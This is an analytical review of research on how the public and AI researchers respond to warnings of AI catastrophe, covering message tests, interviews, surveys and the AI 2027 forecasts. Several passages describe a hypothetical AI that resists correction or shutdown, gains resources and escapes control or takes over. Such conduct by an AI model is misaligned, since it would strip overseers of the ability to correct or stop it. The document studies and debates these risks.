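There is much less research on warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

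Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction and other existential risks scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six. The researchers concluded that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

The result supports a narrower claim, because forced choices only produce a ranking, and one theme has to come last even if every message would persuade people to sign. The study had no comparison group that read no message, so it cannot show that warnings of extinction discourage anyone. The researchers also did not observe anyone signing or writing anything. Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its average. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its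 user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, and a badly worded message could have lowered the average for extinction.

All four authors work in or near advocacy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wanted to find messages that would mobilise people. They also accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do badly.

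Their explanation is weaker than their survey. They suggest that people reject a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it reminds them of their own deaths, an idea from terror management theory in psychology. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. The theory itself is in some doubt, since 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of its classic findings in a project published in 2022.

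Trippenbach and colleagues also explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion when warnings about AI had not. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers, who knew of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Sagan had the same advantage that autumn, but people who warn about AI have no comparable disaster to cite.

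### The people in these experiments

Nearly all the participants in this research were members of the public. They were students, people who answer online surveys for small payments, or members of samples chosen to resemble a national population. We can't infer from their responses how experts would react to an alarming claim about their own subject.

Most of the experiments leave out informed readers checking the claims, which caused Sagan and Jem Bendell so much trouble. Experts may also hear warnings from the same person many times and discuss the claims with colleagues, and the warning may be a criticism of their own work. We can learn little about any of this from a difference of a few points on a scale of concern, measured once.

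In the 27-country experiment, messages about scientific agreement worked better on people who had not heard them before. If the same is true of experts, a familiar warning would move them even less than it moves the public, but that is a guess. Warnings of mortal danger moved many people who already work on AI safety to act, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes them unusual and a poor guide to everyone else. By the same reasoning, a message that fails with voters might still persuade a specialist. The only good way to find out is to study AI researchers themselves.

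Experts' confidence about which messages will backfire also deserves some suspicion. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, academics, including behavioural scientists, predicted how each message would affect Americans. They did better than the public at predicting changes in belief and policy support. But neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, even compared with simple rules such as assuming that no message would have any effect.

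## How do AI researchers respond to warnings of catastrophe?

In surveys, most AI researchers agree that catastrophic risk deserves attention, but relatively few think a catastrophe is likely, and some dislike how other people warn them about it. Only a few studies, all small, have presented AI researchers with a warning and recorded their responses, and none found a backlash. A researcher who is unmoved by a warning may have rejected the claim, disliked the style, or never encountered the argument, and these reasons are easy to confuse.

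The argument for catastrophic risk begins with companies trying to build AI systems that are better than people at almost all intellectual work, including AI research. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their rules, so they cannot be sure what goals a system will pursue. Staying switched on and gaining money, computers or influence would help a system reach almost any goal, a pattern researchers call "instrumental convergence". A system with the wrong goal might therefore resist correction, and if it were more capable than its overseers, it might succeed. People could not learn from the mistake if the system killed them or permanently took away their power. Competition adds to the danger, because a company that stops to check its system may fall behind one that does not. Sceptics dispute every step, and the argument describes how a catastrophe could happen without giving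 its probability.

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed it.

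The sentence contains no date, probability or policy, so people with very different views could sign it. That year Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could have signed just as honestly.

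### What 28 researchers liked to read

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns, who both supported work on AI safety, tested several introductions to the subject on the people they most wanted to reach. They picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 28 took part. The participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The combined ratings gave this order:

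1. "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt
2. A recorded talk by Gates and a text by Sam Bowman, about level
3. Texts by John Schulman and Stuart Russell, about level
4. A text by Ajeya Cotra
5. A text by Joseph Carlsmith

Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell are AI researchers. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wrote in a more philosophical style. Gates and Burns admired the two lowest-ranked texts and knew that many people already worried about AI admired them too. So if they had followed their own taste, they would have sent researchers the wrong texts.

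Participants made the same complaints in their written comments. They found some texts too philosophical or speculative, disliked the emphasis on fear and existential risk, and wanted more empirical evidence. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers.

These complaints are hard to separate, because each text had its own author, subject and style. A reader of the results suggested showing the same text under different names, since researchers may call an argument "deep" when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. Nobody involved had the money or the access to researchers to try this. The high rating for Gates's talk is some evidence against such a bias, because Gates was not an AI researcher. But the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, which may have raised the rating.

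Other readers objected that Gates and Burns had measured whether people liked a text, not whether it persuaded them that AI was dangerous. An article unrelated to AI risk could have won by these measures. Steinhardt's four-post series is mainly about how AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and it discusses catastrophe only briefly, mostly in the last post. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish the series and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that the field existed and why people in it were worried.

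One reader defended the gentler approach, arguing that if an uncontroversial text gets researchers thinking about related questions, they may be more open to the full argument a year later, or may even work it out themselves. This alarmed another reader, who replied that people should choose arguments because they are true, not because they are convincing. A technique for winning people over works equally well for false claims, so its success is not evidence of who is right.

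The first reader answered that he had never proposed saying anything untrue and would be happy for sceptics to use the same technique on him. He also thought it more respectful to suggest a topic than to push a conclusion, since people who think about the topic may decide that the person who raised it is wrong. His defence works for a teacher who starts with the easier material, but less well for someone who hides the conclusion he is leading to, because researchers who find out later may feel managed. Stephen Schneider's hope of being both effective and honest faces the same difficulty.

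### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two large conferences. Gates presented them with two parts of the argument: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that these systems will have a reason to prevent people from shutting them off.

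The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Those who disagreed expected developers to solve such problems in the ordinary course of their work, or to catch them by testing systems before release. Some thought that nobody would design a system with a goal that made it resist shutdown, or that people and other AI systems would supervise it. Others pointed out that people also fail to do what others want, and society copes. Seventeen researchers worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven considered other global dangers more serious.

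About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the work of making systems pursue the goals people intend. Many assumed that somebody else, such as a company or government, was already dealing with the problem or soon would be.

Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, and 95 per cent replied. Fifty-one per cent of the participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Those figures are high for a single conversation with a stranger.

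They may also overstate the method's effect. A "lasting effect" could include becoming less worried, and people who gave their time to an interview may want to say that it mattered. Gates had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from the rapid advances in AI that spring and summer. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked said they had changed their minds about something. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have moved, which probably inflated the figure.

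Even so, the interviews are evidence against the idea that AI researchers refuse to listen. In a conversation, unlike in an article, researchers can also state their own objections and get answers to them, without having to hear answers to objections they never had.

Researchers who were interested in the argument were not often interested in working on the problem. Gates asked 55 people whether they might do alignment research, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific problem or an incentive. Some of those who declined wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, but there were few in early 2022.

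### An evening at Harvard

A more recent study followed the audience at a talk presenting one of the starkest versions of the warning. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of this danger for years. On 11 March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, both raising objections and asking him to explain his argument. The audience asked questions at the end.

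Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 members of the audience gave before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer was 40 to 60 per cent before the event and 60 to 80 per cent after it, and the average rose by about 6 percentage points. The change depended on how much people already knew about the argument:

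| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row looks like a backlash among experts, but it consists of two people who lowered their estimates and eight who kept theirs. Suppose that the talk had no consistent effect on experts, so that anyone who moved was as likely to go up as down. The chance that both people would move down is:

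½ × ½ = ¼, or *p* = 0.25

Such a result would occur by chance one time in four. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 0.05, which would have required at least five people to move, all of them downwards. The average fall of 4 points is also about what we would see if two people each moved to the next range down.

Audience members rated their own familiarity with the argument, so an "expert" might have been a campaigner or a retired engineer who had read widely. Only 8 of the 89 people were academic staff or researchers, in any subject. A lower estimate is also not a backlash. Someone can respect a speaker while finding his case weaker than expected, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone trusted Soares less.

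Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the objections, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation for most of the results in the table is that people who already knew the argument had less to learn from hearing it again. This would explain why 75 per cent of those who knew "a great deal" about it did not change their views at all.

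Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in showing that the talk persuaded people. He and Kestin did report the drop among experts in their abstract, although it doesn't help his case. The rise among newcomers is much better supported, but those newcomers had chosen to attend a talk with that title. They answered the same questions immediately after hearing from an advocate, and anonymity may not have removed all the pressure to agree with him.

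### One chance in twenty

AI researchers who have not just heard a talk give much lower figures than the Harvard audience, which started at around 50 per cent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer to the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

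An editor could fairly report the researchers' median as either "AI researchers think extinction very unlikely" or "Half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance of extinction". Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave an outcome as bad as human extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, the figure that Isidor Rabi had refused to call remote.

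Many AI researchers were both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues found that 68 per cent of those they surveyed thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent. Sorting such people into "doomers" and sceptics therefore makes little sense.

The treaty proposal that quotes Bengio describes "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, citing the 38 per cent figure. That overstates the evidence, since most researchers who answered that question put the chance below 10 per cent. But it would be equally wrong to call the danger a fringe concern.

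Some researchers object to the question itself. The survey team invited roughly 20,000 people, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His objection to the framing does not show what probability he would have given.

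If many people declined for his reason, the survey would overstate concern, because those who took part would be more willing to take extinction seriously. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, so such a bias is possible, but one refusal cannot show how large it was. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, responds to criticism of its methods and argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its credibility.

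A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorting the answers by hand (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Existential threat was not the researchers' main concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In the same survey, 54 per cent said that AI had more benefits than risks, 9 per cent said the opposite, and 33 per cent thought the two were about equal (Tech Brew, 2025).

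This need not contradict Grace's result. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still answer "misinformation", because misinformation is already doing harm. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and they may seldom think about extinction unless a survey asks about it. The London survey also dates from the summer of 2024, before AI companies released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

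### A million deaths or $100 billion

Experts gave higher figures in a study that asked about something much less severe than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance.

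"Catastrophic" in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. A million deaths, though horrific, is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. *Climate Endgame* defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity, a threshold some 2,000 times higher. The study's financial threshold is lower still, since Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005.

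That helps to explain why environmental harm and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed practical safeguards. Either could cost the world $100 billion without any AI system escaping human control. A headline that put "catastrophe" next to "18 of 24 risks" would lead many readers to imagine something far worse than what the experts were rating.

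Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. They acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent threshold, and that their examples of catastrophe may not be equally bad. For comparison, they cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

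Their panel was also not a usual sample of AI researchers. Many panel members became co-authors, and the co-authors include specialists in policy and other fields, such as the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. The study is useful for its purpose, comparing one risk with another, but it cannot show how the average published machine-learning researcher regards warnings of extinction.

### Unfamiliar words and familiar ideas

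People who worry about AI often suspect that researchers are sceptical because they don't know the argument. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). He asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements he had based on objections in 42 of Gates's interviews.

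Many researchers did not know AI safety terms. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the terms tended to be more worried. For example, 15 per cent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

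Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. His data give this only modest support. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the two answers have in common:

0.23² = 0.05, or 5 per cent

Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading making them worried. About 9 per cent of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that funded his study. They knew the terms and were worried, which would produce some correlation even if reading about safety changed nobody's mind.

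Researchers who do not know the term "instrumental convergence" may still have considered the idea at length. Most of Field's participants did not know the term, but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

Two other results in the survey seem to conflict. While 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both:

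77 + 43 − 100 = 20 per cent

Those people's views were consistent. They accepted the subject but objected to how others presented it, as did many of the scientists who criticised Carl Sagan. A survey that asked only one of the two questions would have misclassified them.

Field also ran an experiment in which he gave each participant one of four texts at random: an excerpt by Russell, an old essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. Russell's excerpt got the best ratings, which fits the preference for established researchers that Gates and Burns found.

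This is the nearest thing to a proper test of whether alarm backfires on AI researchers, but it is weak. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could reliably detect only large differences between the texts. He could have missed the effect if a vivid scenario put off or persuaded a few readers. Some readers did dislike what they read. Asked what was wrong with their text, one wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another complained that the author had naively extended a line on a graph.

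Complaints of this kind are partly about style and partly about substance. A researcher who calls a scenario dramatic might accept it if it came with evidence, or might find the evidence unconvincing too. We can't tell from Field's ratings which response a researcher would have.

### Two experts who know the argument

Some sceptics know the argument well and think it is wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the probability of an AI catastrophe close to zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the reasoning that these two and other guests gave on the Lex Fridman podcast.

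LeCun argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies and will do so again. For instance, he expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as filters block spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy addressed a different question, whether anyone could guarantee safety permanently. He compared such a guarantee to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

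The two men agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues found that opposing guests in the podcast's debates on extinction also differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. New evidence might settle such disputes, but politer debate or clearer definitions would not.

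Podcast guests are not typical researchers, and the team used language models to extract the arguments and fill in steps the speakers left unstated. Still, Gates's interviewees raised several of the same points about countermeasures and recovery, so those objections are not unique to podcast guests.

### Researchers who give the warning

By 2026 many AI researchers were issuing warnings themselves. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work. Schulman, whose text Gates and Burns had tested four years earlier, signed as chief scientist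 of Thinking Machines, and Jakub Pachocki signed as chief scientist of OpenAI.

The signatories name a particular process that they can see at work, and they make a specific request. Unlike the 2023 sentence, their statement does not mention extinction. Those are roughly the qualities the 28 researchers wanted in 2022, though nobody has tested the statement on sceptics.

Other researchers were blunter. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). In September Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s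 human extinction warning*).

People who sign statements and talk to reporters are self-selected, so their views cannot show what most of their colleagues think. Surveys are better evidence. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024, only 9 per cent had told the London team that risks outweighed benefits, but that was a different question. A researcher may also want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks without expecting human extinction.

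If opinion has shifted, the warnings may not be the main reason. Researchers changed their forecasts sharply once before, between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. Their median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

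## Which patterns carry over to AI researchers?

Two patterns from the climate and nuclear disputes clearly recur in the argument over AI. People disagree about who has the burden of proof, and conditional scenarios turn into predictions with specific dates. Four other patterns recur in part. People who warn about AI have gone to the press early, come from outside the field, tied forecasts to policy demands, and sometimes kept quiet, but there is little direct evidence of how AI researchers react to any of this.

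### Possible or likely

Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi agreed on a probability of 10 per cent but disagreed about how to respond to it. The philosopher Dan Williams holds both of their positions in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), which examines the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, become far more capable than any person and transform the world within a few years. He is sceptical because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and changes on that scale almost never happen. But he knows of no conclusive argument against the claim, so he says sceptics must accept that it may be true, and that this possibility "should weigh heavily on collective decision making".

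Williams therefore applies the higher burden to what people should believe and the lower one to what they should prepare for. This division is sensible, but it leaves open how much preparation a mere possibility justifies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, applies a similar test to plans in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

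Other critics always place the higher burden of proof on people who warn of catastrophe. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor accuses such people of "an unjustified leap" from saying that an apocalypse is possible in principle to saying that it is happening soon.

The comparison with Szilard and Fermi is supported by evidence, since both sides have put their standards of proof in writing. It is inexact, though, because Szilard and Fermi agreed on the probability, while AI experts' estimates range from near zero to 99 per cent. Agreeing on the burden of proof would therefore settle only part of the AI experts' dispute. A warning to researchers should state a probability, the period it covers, and the precaution it would justify. Otherwise some readers will mistake an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe for a failed attempt to show that it will.

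### A year in the title

Protesters turned the IPCC's conditional range of dates for 1.5°C of warming into "12 years". People similarly reduced AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario, to a single date, although that date was in its title.

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI becomes good at writing code and helps build its own successors. By late 2027 the fourth system makes a year's worth of research progress every week and threatens to escape control. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on and humanity dies. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn the team's forecasts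 into a narrative.

*AI 2027* is deliberately detailed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but he still thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even if any particular one was unlikely.

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were later. An invented forecast shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that someone gives the following chances that a milestone will arrive in each year, and leaves the remaining 45 per cent for 2030 or later:

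| Year | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |

This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for the milestone, but that there is a 70 per cent chance it will come later. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent.

*AI 2027* explained the difference in a footnote when it appeared, and in November 2025 it moved the explanation to the top "to prevent misunderstandings". Journalists had some basis for the misunderstanding. In a *New York Times* column reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo himself predicted AI systems "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", although his median at the time was 2028.

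The medians have moved a good deal since, and in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work:

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
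|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

At first, events seemed to justify the later dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75 per cent. Then the forecasts began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

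The largest change came in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

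Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and his colleagues' model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November. They mostly concluded that the model was wrong, rather than that METR's estimate was too high. But METR said it would not be surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up at the bottom of that range would conflict much less with the model's forecast.

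Reactions have varied. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer largely supporting METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many sceptics accept that AI may automate its own development but expect progress to stall afterwards for lack of data about the rest of the world, and METR's report contains nothing that should change their minds.

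For more than a year, it was also unclear whether the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project admitted this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August. The project's supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for a slowdown, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. The forecasts now give dates for the case where AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible.

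This pattern also rests on evidence, but the harm to credibility is still inferred by analogy. Some scientists feared that the "12 years" slogan would hurt their credibility in 2030, and the AI Futures Project may face the same test at the end of 2027. If governments or companies slow development, as the team wants, the date will pass without testing the forecast, and critics will probably count it as a failure anyway. People who write for researchers should keep the year out of the title, put the condition in the same sentence as the date, and give the chance that the event will come later. The team's public record of its old forecasts is also worth copying, because it lets readers see that the dates moved both earlier and later.

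### The newspapers and the code

Carl Sagan's magazine article appeared almost eight weeks before the scientific paper, which left out data that other researchers needed. *AI 2027* also reached newspaper readers within days, but the columnist who covered it had asked a specialist to review it. The specialist, Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence".

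Eleven weeks after publication, titotal (2025), a computational physicist, released a much more detailed check, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which goes through the model behind the dates line by line. This was possible because the model was public, and it was only about 300 lines of code. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out. He had already released an improved model, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. In July Lifland moved his median estimate for when AGI will arrive from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

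The exchange went much better than the one over nuclear winter. Nobody had to wait for missing data or call a physicist to check what he had actually said.

The newspapers caused more trouble when the dates changed. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The team complained that this and several other articles had compared its old mode with a new figure calculated differently, which made the change look larger than it was. Some had also mistaken results based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. The team conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently.

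Its November forecast was published more hurriedly. Lifland and his colleagues wrote that they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Tadepalli's objections appeared twelve days later. If the forecast is right about 2027, waiting several months for reviewers would use up much of the time a warning is meant to provide, but publishing first lets any mistake reach many people before anyone finds it.

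This pattern therefore carries over only in part. AI forecasts reach the public before specialists have finished checking them, but specialists can start checking the same day if the forecasters release everything. Anyone issuing a warning should do that and, before talking to journalists, should ask at least one likely critic to look for errors. There is no good evidence yet that early publicity alone has turned AI researchers against a claim.

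### Who gets to speak about AI?

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, told a reporter to look at the climate evidence for himself instead of consulting a climate scientist. Machine-learning researchers could likewise complain that some of the people who warn them lack formal credentials in machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky is self-taught, Alexander is a blogger, and Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI. According to the *New York Times* column, Kokotajlo and Lifland both have ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has warned about AI for years.

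But it is hard to find a researcher who rejects the argument for that reason. Farhadi objected to the evidence behind *AI 2027*, not to its authors' training. The small study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns found that researchers preferred texts by other researchers, but it could not separate the effect of the author from that of the style. For now, the claim that AI researchers resent outsiders rests mostly on analogy and plausibility.

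The boundary between insiders and outsiders is also less clear than it was in climate science. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the companies that now lead the field. If that is right, Yudkowsky, an outsider, helped create the companies where many of the insiders work. Many of the people giving the warning in 2026 are AI researchers themselves, which weakens the complaint further.

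Outsiders can be useful as critics as well as warners. The physicist titotal, for example, admitted to being "certainly no expert" on AI, claimed knowledge only of computational modelling, and discussed only the model. Someone from outside machine learning who addresses researchers could do the same by saying which parts of the argument they can vouch for and letting a researcher in the field present the rest.

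### A forecast with a demand attached

Sagan argued that because nuclear winter was possible, the superpowers should scrap more than 90% of their nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky made an equally large demand in a 2023 *Time* editorial. He wanted governments to stop large AI training runs everywhere, and nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to enforce this.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is a sympathetic critique of Yudkowsky's editorial. Its author accepts the logic that risking many deaths is better than the certainty of everyone dying, and finds the premises at least plausible. But he objects that Yudkowsky never took readers through the steps of the argument, barely acknowledged how drastic the measure was and did not discuss alternatives. Readers who saw the demand before the argument would have had little reason to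 keep reading.

The AI Futures Project began more cautiously. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. By November 2026 the team was using its forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. This is a natural conclusion given the team's expectations, but it gives opponents of a pause a reason to look for faults in the forecast and supporters a reason not to.

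No study has shown that AI researchers reject a forecast because they dislike the policy, so the second half of the pattern applies to them only by analogy. The best evidence is John Kotcher's experiment on the public, in which a fictional climate scientist lost credibility for recommending nuclear power but not for other statements. Some people who disputed the November forecast liked the policy. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks "we need more time" but still considers the team's probability too high.

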